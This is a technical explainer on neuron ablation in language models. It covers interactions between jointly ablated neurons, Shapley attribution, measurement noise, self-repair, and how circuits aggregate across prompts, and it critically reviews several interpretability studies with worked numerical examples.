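Conductance and integrated gradients divide a known total, so their neuron scores add up by construction. Ablation effects carry no such guarantee. Researchers can therefore ablate a set of neurons one at a time, ablate them all together, and check whether the single effects account for the joint one. Let $E(S)$ be the drop in the output after joint ablation of every neuron in the set $S$. The interaction of the set is its joint effect minus the sum of its members' single effects:

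$$I(S) = E(S) - \sum_{u\in S} E(\{u\}).$$

### Redundant neurons and neurons needed together

Two neurons, A and B, each have an activation of 1. In one network the output is the larger of the two activations, and in another it is the smaller, so both networks output 1. Removing A from the first network leaves the output at 1 because B's activation is still 1, but removing A from the second lowers the output to 0.

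| Output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Restore A only | Restore B only | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger activation (redundant) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller activation (needed together) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time would miss both neurons in the first network and count one effect twice in the second. The last three columns show the results of setting both neurons to zero and then restoring activations. Restoring one neuron at a time finds the redundant neurons but misses those needed together, so running both tests shows which case applies.

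An interaction of zero doesn't prove that neurons act independently. Suppose a layer contains one redundant pair and one pair needed together, and the output adds the two pairs' results. The single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 2. The joint effect is also 2, so the interaction is zero. Testing each pair separately would reveal both dependencies.

Neurons in the same MLP block can't interact inside it, because the block's output is an exact sum over them. Any interaction arises afterwards, in later layers, in the final normalisation or in the output measure. The measure alone can produce a large interaction. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the correct one's logit is 4 higher, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that difference. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, is 0.018. Removing one neuron raises it to 0.127, and removing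 both raises it to 0.693. The neurons' separate effects on the loss sum to 0.218, but their joint effect is 0.675, even though their effects on the logit difference add up exactly.

### Sharing out the interaction with Shapley values

Shapley values, which average over orders of removal, can divide the joint effect of a set of neurons just as they did for two blocks. In a set $N$ of $n$ neurons, the value of neuron $u$ is

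$$\phi_u = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{u\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[E(S\cup\{u\}) - E(S)\bigr].$$

In the redundant pair, removing a neuron has an effect of 0 if it is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, for an average of 1/2. In the pair needed together, the effects are 1 and 0, which also average 1/2. With two neurons, each neuron's value is its effect when removed alone plus half the interaction.

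The values are identical for these two networks, which work in opposite ways, so the interaction is worth reporting alongside them.

Calculating exact values takes 1,024 runs for 10 neurons and about $10^{30}$ for 100. A method that needs fewer runs removes the neurons one by one in a random order and credits each with the change its removal causes. For a layer of 8,960 neurons, one order takes 8,960 runs per prompt, and averaging 100 orders takes 896,000. The credits sum to the layer's effect after a single order, however inaccurate the individual values are, so a correct total doesn't show that enough orders were averaged. Dividing the layer into ten groups and calculating exact values for the groups takes only 1,024 runs.

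### Single neurons and groups of 100

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra made a large-scale comparison of the effects of ablating neurons individually and jointly. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has 250,880 MLP neurons, 8,960 in each layer. Mishra measured how much each ablation raised the model's average loss on the tokens of its own reasoning about GSM8K problems.

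The median effect of a single neuron was $2.4\times10^{-5}$, about a quarter of the noise floor. The noise floor, $1.0\times10^{-4}$, came from a sham perturbation roughly as large as a rounding error. Mishra also computed importance scores separately on two halves of the problems and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

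| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For groups larger than 100, the correlation stayed above 0.8.

Mishra then compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, so the signs disagreed in 90% of groups. The group effect had a median size of about a tenth of the sum. Mishra concluded that single-neuron effects cancel each other and advised researchers to score groups of at least 100 neurons or larger units such as attention heads.

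### Could rounding explain the result?

The single-neuron measurements probably share some systematic offset. Their sums all had the same sign, which independent errors, equally likely to go either way, would produce less than once in 100 trillion tries. Cancellation between positive and negative single-neuron effects probably doesn't explain these numbers, because it would make the sums small, and they were about ten times as large as the group effects.

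One possible source is the unablated run, if its loss was subtracted from each ablated run's loss to get the single-neuron effects. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If rounding made the unablated run's loss slightly too high, every effect would be too low by the same amount. The sum of 100 single-neuron effects would include this error 100 times, while the group measurement would include it once.

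The same pattern can appear even when the neurons don't interact. In a hypothetical group of 100 neurons, ablating each one truly raises the loss by $10^{-6}$, but every measurement comes out too low by $10^{-5}$. The measured single-neuron effects then sum to $100\times(10^{-6}-10^{-5}) = -9\times10^{-4}$. The measured group effect is $10^{-4}-10^{-5} = 9\times10^{-5}$, which has the opposite sign and is a tenth of the size.

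If the neurons' effects are estimated with gradients, some of the disagreement between their sum and the layer's effect could also be estimation error. Mishra specifies attribution patching, a gradient-based method, for estimating neurons' effects, but reports that it failed a validation test on single neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.65 against true ablation.

The improvement at larger group sizes doesn't need interactions either. Suppose single effects are independent and additive with variance $s^2$, and every measurement has noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected correlation between the two halves for groups of $G$ neurons is

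$$\rho(G) = \frac{G s^2}{G s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Setting $\rho(100)$ to 0.781 gives $\rho$ = 0.03 for single neurons and 0.52 for groups of 30. Mishra found 0.059 and 0.367, so most of the improvement in larger groups could come from the effects growing larger while the noise stays constant. The threshold of 100 would then reflect the precision of the measurement, and a more precise measurement would lower it.

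Several checks could distinguish between these explanations. One could repeat the test with 32-bit numbers, sum the effects of 100 sham perturbations to see whether the total is also negative, or split each group of 100 into ten groups of ten. In the example above, this split would raise the sum from $-9\times10^{-4}$ to zero, because the sum would include the offset only ten times. The preprint reports none of these checks and tests granularity in only one model family, so it is good evidence that single effects were hard to measure in this setting but weak evidence that they cancel.

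Another of Mishra's experiments shows that scores for individual neurons still carried information. Ablating the top-ranked 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. A ranking can therefore identify an important group of neurons even when it is too noisy to trust for any one of them.

### Why subject–verb agreement gives a different picture

For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Yao and colleagues found a smaller circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. It was nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set of units they searched, which had about 6,000 times as many MLP neurons. They excluded the layer-0 MLP from the search because ablating it damages the whole model. A 2024 study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found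 that a single neuron supplied most of one MLP block's contribution to the choice of verb.

These experiments measured one logit difference at one token, whereas Mishra averaged the loss over a whole chain of reasoning. If a neuron changes the loss by 0.01 on one token of a 200-token solution, the average changes by $5\times10^{-5}$. That is half of Mishra's noise floor, although the effect on that one token is 100 times the floor.

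The agreement experiments also compared sentences that differ only in grammatical number, so shared influences cancel. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, the leading neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. If its activation is +2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, switching from one sentence to the other changes it by 4, while replacing it with its average over both changes it by only 2.

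Arora and colleagues also tested their neurons as a set, so their result doesn't require each neuron to have a measurable effect on its own. It is compatible with Mishra's finding that the effects of groups are easier to measure.

Even for agreement, the strongest neurons may not account for the total effect. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found neurons in multilingual BERT that strongly favour the correct verb and many more that weakly oppose it, leaving the model with only a weak overall preference. Looking only at the top neurons would overstate that preference. Yao and colleagues also found neurons in their circuit that seem to oppose agreement.

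### Self-repair in later layers

The effects of ablating neurons one at a time and together can also differ because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated ones. McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in whole layers. Wang and colleagues had already seen it in GPT-2 small, where they ablated the heads that copy the right name and backup heads took over part of the job.

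*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes two later findings. McDougall and colleagues showed that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model is predicting, so weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression. Rushing and Nanda found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

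Repair by a later layer can make independent neurons look redundant. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the answer's score, and a later layer makes up any shortfall below 2 but can add at most 1. Removing one neuron leaves the score unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1, as in the redundant pair. If the researcher holds the later layer at its normal output, removing either neuron lowers the score by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2.

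Ahmad and colleagues argue that such units already oppose the signal in the normal model, and that ablation only releases this opposition rather than causing the units to switch on in response to damage. They tested this on four models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact, and found a core of one or two MLP neurons in each model. Swapping the core's activations for those from the other statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a single neuron had this effect, so the effect of one neuron can exceed the noise floor.

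The researchers then set the core neuron to a series of values between those on the two statements and beyond. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the other statement's activation minus the current one's, the neuron's value at dose $\lambda$ is

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives it the other statement's value. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

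$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal model, +1 at dose 0 and +4 at dose −1. All three values lie on the same line, though someone who compared only the normal and ablated models might think the unit had switched from opposing the verdict to rescuing it. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

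Of the 81 later units they tested (neurons and other directions in the weight matrices), 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±½ well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the later unit's input weights.

A straight line between normal values doesn't rule out every other mechanism, because many smooth curves look straight over a short range. The researchers acknowledge this and found that the response levels off past dose −1. They also chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 68 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general.

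Ahmad and colleagues tested additivity directly by changing two cores, separately and together. Changing both moved the later units more than changing either one, and at low doses the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. They attribute the excess to the fact that when only one core is changed, the other still carries part of the signal.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports their account. As ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M were removed one after another, suppression by other heads fell gradually towards zero, which fits the idea of a standing opposition. Backup heads, by contrast, contributed more after full ablation, but cutting only the removed heads' direct input to selected later heads did not reproduce this increase. The backup heads' response must therefore depend partly on other routes through the network.

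Compensation also depends on what an ablation removes, not just on the size of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of equal size at the same positions. The random disturbances did not produce the same compensation.

### Windows of adjacent layers

The same problem arises between layers. The blocks in the linear two-block example have an interaction of 5 − (4 + 3) = −2. Patching can give the opposite error. If a later layer responds only when two earlier layers both supply their normal output, restoring only one has no effect, but restoring both recovers the answer. Researchers therefore sometimes patch or block several adjacent layers together, but the combined effect doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

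*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compares single layers with windows in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the name on 66.9% of questions. They then blocked attention to each option's name from its marker token, where the model reads off the option's score.

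Blocking layers 14 to 17 cut the rate by 50.7 percentage points, to 16.2%. The largest drop from blocking a single layer was 41.2 points, at layer 16. Khan and colleagues inferred that several layers read the name redundantly, because blocking any one layer lowered the rate less than blocking all four. But layers with separate, additive effects would give the same result. Redundancy requires the drop from blocking all four layers to exceed the sum of the single-layer drops, and they did not calculate that sum. Blocking layer 17 alone lowered the rate by at least 5 points, so the drops for layers 16 and 17 sum to at least 46.2 points. Layers 14 and 15 could easily account for the remaining 4.5 points or less without any interaction.

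A separate patching experiment also indicates that layer 16 is important. The researchers copied the residual stream at the marker tokens from a run with the original names into the run with swapped names. On the question types they used to select components, copying after layer 15 restored 41% of the right option's lead, and copying after layer 16 restored 90%. Each copied vector includes everything the layers up to that point added at those positions, so the jump shows where the information arrives without the researchers having to choose a window.

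### A few neurons that disable the whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Three were enough in Qwen2.5-72B, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.2 to about 22,400, and in Gemma-7B, where it rose from 10 to about $6\times10^{21}$.

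As a control, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters. Perplexity, averaged over ten random draws, rose only gradually.

They define a neuron very broadly. Their percentages imply about 62 million neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 131,072 MLP neurons in the usual sense. Most of the critical ones are in the down-projection, and removing even 1,000 top-ranked units from the MLP's earlier projections did far less damage. So the result doesn't show that three ordinary MLP neurons can disable a model.

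In two small models, Qin and colleagues measured perplexity for every combination of four critical neurons, which is enough to calculate exact Shapley values. The table gives the values for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. An effect of 1 means perplexity rises tenfold.

| Neuron | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 1.246 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 1.238 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 1.237 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1.226 |
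| Sum | 0.039 | 4.947 |

The joint effect is 4.947, and more than 99% of it is interaction. Removing any three of the neurons left perplexity below 25, compared with 17.9 in the intact model, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. These results fit redundancy better than they fit the circuit that Qin and colleagues suggest, in which each neuron depends on the others. Any one of the four is enough to keep the model working, whereas in such a circuit removing one should have done most of the damage.

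The final perplexity is also worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of roughly 128,000, the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The damaged model must therefore be concentrating probability on wrong tokens, which suggests that the ablation disrupts later layers as well as removing information.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used stronger controls. They looked for "keystone neurons", which are highly active on four kinds of prompt: general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. They count each row or column of a model's projection matrices as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 71.3% to 70.6%.

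Removing random neurons from the same type of projection did little harm, so the location of the keystone neurons did not explain the collapse. The size of their weights did not explain it either. Removing the neurons with the largest weights lowered general-knowledge accuracy only to 67.6%, although it did more damage in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeros also reduced every score to zero, so zeroing was not the cause. Random removal had the same effect on all four benchmarks only when about 144,000 neurons were removed.

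Random removal did more harm in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model in Mishra's experiment. Removing random neurons raised perplexity on web text from 69 to 501, and removing the keystone neurons raised it to 521, but only removing the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons raised perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5, yet every benchmark score fell to zero. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would usually score above zero, so the model may have stopped giving answers in a form the benchmark could recognise.

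Removing these neurons damages nearly all behaviours at once, so they don't explain any one behaviour. Ji and colleagues found largely the same set when they replaced the prompts with others of the same four kinds, and the neurons' activations were high but relatively steady. Losing them would stop a model from choosing "are" after "the parents", but also from doing arithmetic. Researchers therefore need to test a neuron with a large ablation effect on other tasks before treating it as part of a particular mechanism.

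### A procedure for checking the sum

The first step is to measure the noise floor using the same code and number format as the real experiment. Khan and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with their own values and confirmed that the output did not change at all. For neurons, one can also make many sham changes, each the size of a rounding error, and add up their effects. If the effects of 100 sham changes don't sum to roughly zero, neither the sum of 100 single-neuron effects nor the interaction calculated from it is reliable.

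Next, one can rank the neurons separately on two halves of the prompts. Mishra required a rank correlation of at least 0.7 between the two rankings. If the correlation for single neurons is lower, one can use more prompts, a more precise number format or a more specific output measure, or combine neurons into groups until the ranking is stable. The right group size depends on the noise, so the minimum is not always 100.

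Group ablation then requires measuring three effects on the same prompts: ablating the chosen neurons together, ablating all the other neurons in the block, and ablating the whole block. Ablating random groups of the same size from the same block shows how much damage to expect from removing that many neurons. A disturbance of matching size, like those in the MambaVision experiment, shows whether the effect depends on the neurons' content or only on the size of the disturbance.

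Each measurement should use both zero and mean ablation, because the two can change a neuron by very different amounts. For example, a neuron's activation might be 6 on a true statement, 2 on the matching false one and 3 on average over the dataset. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, mean ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −0.5, while zero ablation gives −2, which is well beyond the false statement's value of −1. In other cases the choice matters little. After Khan and colleagues ablated Laya's ten most important heads, the model followed the name on 66.9% of held-out questions with mean ablation and 65.0% with zero ablation. If the results differ a lot, mean ablation is usually the better guide to normal behaviour.

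Finally, the report of the result should include the part that the neurons do not explain. If $S$ is the chosen set and $R$ is the rest of the block, the residual interaction is

$$E(S\cup R) - E(S) - E(R).$$

For example, ablating a whole block might lower the logit difference by 3.0, ablating 200 chosen neurons by 2.1 (70% of the block's effect), and ablating the rest by 0.4 (13%). The remaining 0.5 (17%) appears only when both sets are ablated together, so it can't be attributed to either set alone.

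## From single prompts to a general account

Neuron scores are usually computed for one prompt, while layer profiles are usually averaged over many. Connecting the two therefore requires a rule for combining neuron scores across prompts, and this choice can change which neurons seem important.

### Averages, counts and unions

The table shows how much each of four hypothetical neurons adds to the right answer's logit on four prompts. The last column counts the prompts on which the neuron's effect is one of the two largest in absolute value.

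| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average absolute value | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

A researcher who wants two neurons would choose A and B by average effect, B and C by average absolute effect, and A and C by how often each neuron is in a prompt's top two. The union of the top-two lists for each prompt contains all four neurons, and only C is on every list. Averaging favours B, which matters on only one prompt, and misses C, whose positive and negative effects cancel out. Counting ignores the size of B's effect. The union can only grow as the researcher adds prompts, so it eventually includes neurons that reached the top two by chance.

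### When one average covers several mechanisms

Averaging also assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, broke this assumption by mixing two tasks in equal parts. In one mixture, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either added two numbers or recalled which object was in which box. The researchers scored the connections between heads and MLP blocks on each prompt, averaged the scores, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit.

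| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither. High faithfulness therefore does not prove that the prompts share a mechanism.

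Rai and colleagues then wrote variants of single tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across 136 pairs in three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. A one-way transfer could mean that one circuit contains most of the other, so only the last 7 pairs are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Even so, faithfulness could drop a lot between variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. As a remedy, the researchers propose clustering prompts by their individual scores and finding a circuit for each cluster.

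Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are more pessimistic. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when the researchers patched it into another. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that single-prompt circuits form distinct clusters when the model has to pick the correct name from two.

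However, low overlap between circuits doesn't always mean that a circuit fails on other prompts. Rai and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections the two circuits share by the number found in either. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction. Overlap alone could hardly have predicted which circuits would transfer.

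Some variation between circuits comes from the scoring method. The usual method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), uses the IG-inputs formula described earlier, which can assign a score of only 2/3 to a neuron that contributes 1. A neuron with a linear effect of 0.8 would receive its full 0.8 and wrongly rank higher. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks such contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000, and circuits based on conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did.

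Averaging faithfulness over prompts raises a separate problem because faithfulness is a ratio. If switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 connections, but about 80 away for a larger circuit. They traced such extreme values mainly to small denominators. Dividing the circuit's average change by the model's average change keeps a few prompts with small denominators from dominating the result.

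### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani make the most direct comparison of components and neurons across prompts. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, picking the right one of two names, choosing an object's colour from lettered options, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 200 others. They scored attention heads and whole MLP blocks with both EAP-IG and RelP, and separately scored MLP neurons with the same two methods.

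The circuit $C_i$ for prompt $i$ contains the highest-scoring $K\%$ of units. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least a fraction $P$ of these single-prompt circuits, which is a counting rule. The main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50\%$. Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

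Li and Subramani compared each task circuit with a matched random control, which has the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from outside the task circuit. Necessity is the extra damage from ablating the circuit rather than the control, as a share of normal accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without control}-\text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

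If accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 75% without the control and falls to 30% without the circuit, necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

A circuit can be necessary for a task because every task needs it. To test for this, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablation of task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ among $m$ tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B.$$

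For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

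The same components recur across prompts, but they matter about as much for one task as for another. Few neurons recur, but ablating those that do damages their own task far more than ablating other neuron circuits does. These results come from zero ablation. With mean ablation, the gaps were similar for components (1.6 and 6.9 points) and larger for neurons (36.1 and 30.7 points).

The averages combine some very different results. With RelP, the component gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models but close to zero in the other three. Boolean logic had low necessity at both scales, though some models scored only slightly above chance on it to begin with.

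On the name task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template and the features that select the name vary by prompt. Selecting units by how often they recur across prompts can therefore discard the ones that produce the answer.

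### Is the top 10% the same criterion at both scales?

Li and Subramani's models have roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons as components, so the top 10% of components can cover a very different share of a model's neurons than the top 10% of neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks, which contain 92% of the model's MLP neurons, whereas a single-prompt neuron circuit contains only 10%.

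At this size, component-level circuits almost inevitably show high reuse and low specificity. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, and ablating either set removes nearly all of the model's MLP computation, which would damage most tasks. The matched control also fails, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. The same problem occurs in Llama 3.2 3B, where the top 10% of components on addition prompts includes all 28 MLP blocks. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in Gemma, which may be why the specificity gap it gives there is larger.

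For neurons, 10% may be too many. In Gemma 2 2B, that is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Many of the 24,000 probably have tiny scores, and single-neuron scores are noisy, so the neurons that are selected could change from prompt to prompt for no meaningful reason.

If so, smaller circuits should be more consistent, and they are for addition in Gemma 2 2B. Reuse can't exceed the size of the task circuit divided by the size of a single-prompt circuit. With $K = 10$, the task circuit has about 851 neurons, which limits reuse to about 4%. With $K = 1$, it has about 348 neurons out of roughly 2,400 per prompt, which raises the limit to about 15%. Even that limit is far below the figures for components, so low-scoring neurons explain only part of the difference.

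The specificity result is more robust. Neuron circuits remained specific at every size tested, although the gap shrank to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP at $K = 30$. Component circuits were mostly not very specific from $K = 5$ upwards. At $K = 1$, where a Gemma circuit has at most three components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the units that appeared on every prompt, then ablated only the components that two tasks' circuits did not share. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on different tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

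A fairer test would find the smallest set of components at each scale that preserves the same share of the output on each prompt, say 80%, and then measure reuse. This would match circuits by how much of the output they preserve rather than by the percentage of the model they occupy.

### How far two scoring methods agree

The two scoring methods often select different components for the same task. In Li and Subramani's results, changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for one task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

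The 0.56 partly reflects the number of MLP blocks in EAP-IG circuits. In one Gemma model, the circuits for Boolean logic and for the name task were identical. But the number of MLP blocks doesn't explain why the methods disagree about a single task. Their component scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of just 0.36. RelP holds attention weights constant, and Li and Subramani calculated its coefficients on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG instead averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. Each method could therefore miss effects that the other detects.

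For neurons, the order is reversed, and the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped more (average Jaccard index of 0.16) than one method's circuits for different tasks (at most 0.12 on average in any model). The methods agreed most on addition, with Jaccard indices between 0.32 and 0.43. Neurons that both methods select are good candidates for ablation, and there are more of them for addition than for the other tasks.

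### Arithmetic by many heuristics

A layer can contribute steadily across prompts even when its active neurons change. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each adds 2 to the right answer's logit only when the answer ends in a different digit, one per neuron. The layer adds 2 on every prompt, but each neuron is active on only a tenth of them. If a component must contribute on at least 50% of prompts to count as part of the task circuit, the layer stays in and all ten neurons drop out. Averaging each neuron's contribution over all prompts would instead give it a score of 0.2, and the ten scores would add up to the layer's 2.

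Something similar may happen when language models do arithmetic. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues mapped the main components involved and traced how information flows between them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, then examined the neurons inside these components. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was a single token, so the models gave each answer in one prediction.

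The researchers began with whole components, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each operation. They patched in activations from a random prompt with a different answer and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP block mattered at the positions of the numbers and the operator. A few heads copied this information to the last position, where the middle and late MLP blocks had strong effects. The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Linear probes could extract the answer with high accuracy only from the last position, starting at layer 16.

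They then patched single neurons in the later MLP blocks and ranked them by average effect across prompts. For each operation, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in all. These are roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, yet the circuit remained highly faithful when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages.

Many of the 3,200 neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand leaves a certain remainder on division, when its digits fit a pattern, or when both operands are equal. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly, so the model needs several to answer correctly. For "226 − 68 =", the layer-24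 neuron narrows the range, and neurons that respond to other patterns help single out 158.

To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers listed the $k$ prompts that fit a heuristic and the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active. For heuristics that promote an answer directly, they weighted activation by how much the neuron's output vector favours the right answer. A neuron counted as implementing a heuristic if the two lists shared at least 60% of their prompts. By this test, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic. This figure is somewhat generous because each neuron had many chances to match. The remainder rules alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, which can apply to either operand or to the result.

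Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that implemented one heuristic, accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In a second test, they used the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the answer should depend on. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons for heuristics that did not fit the prompt.

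The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. Prompts that Llama 3 8B answered wrongly had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer. The number of matching neurons is thus a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly.

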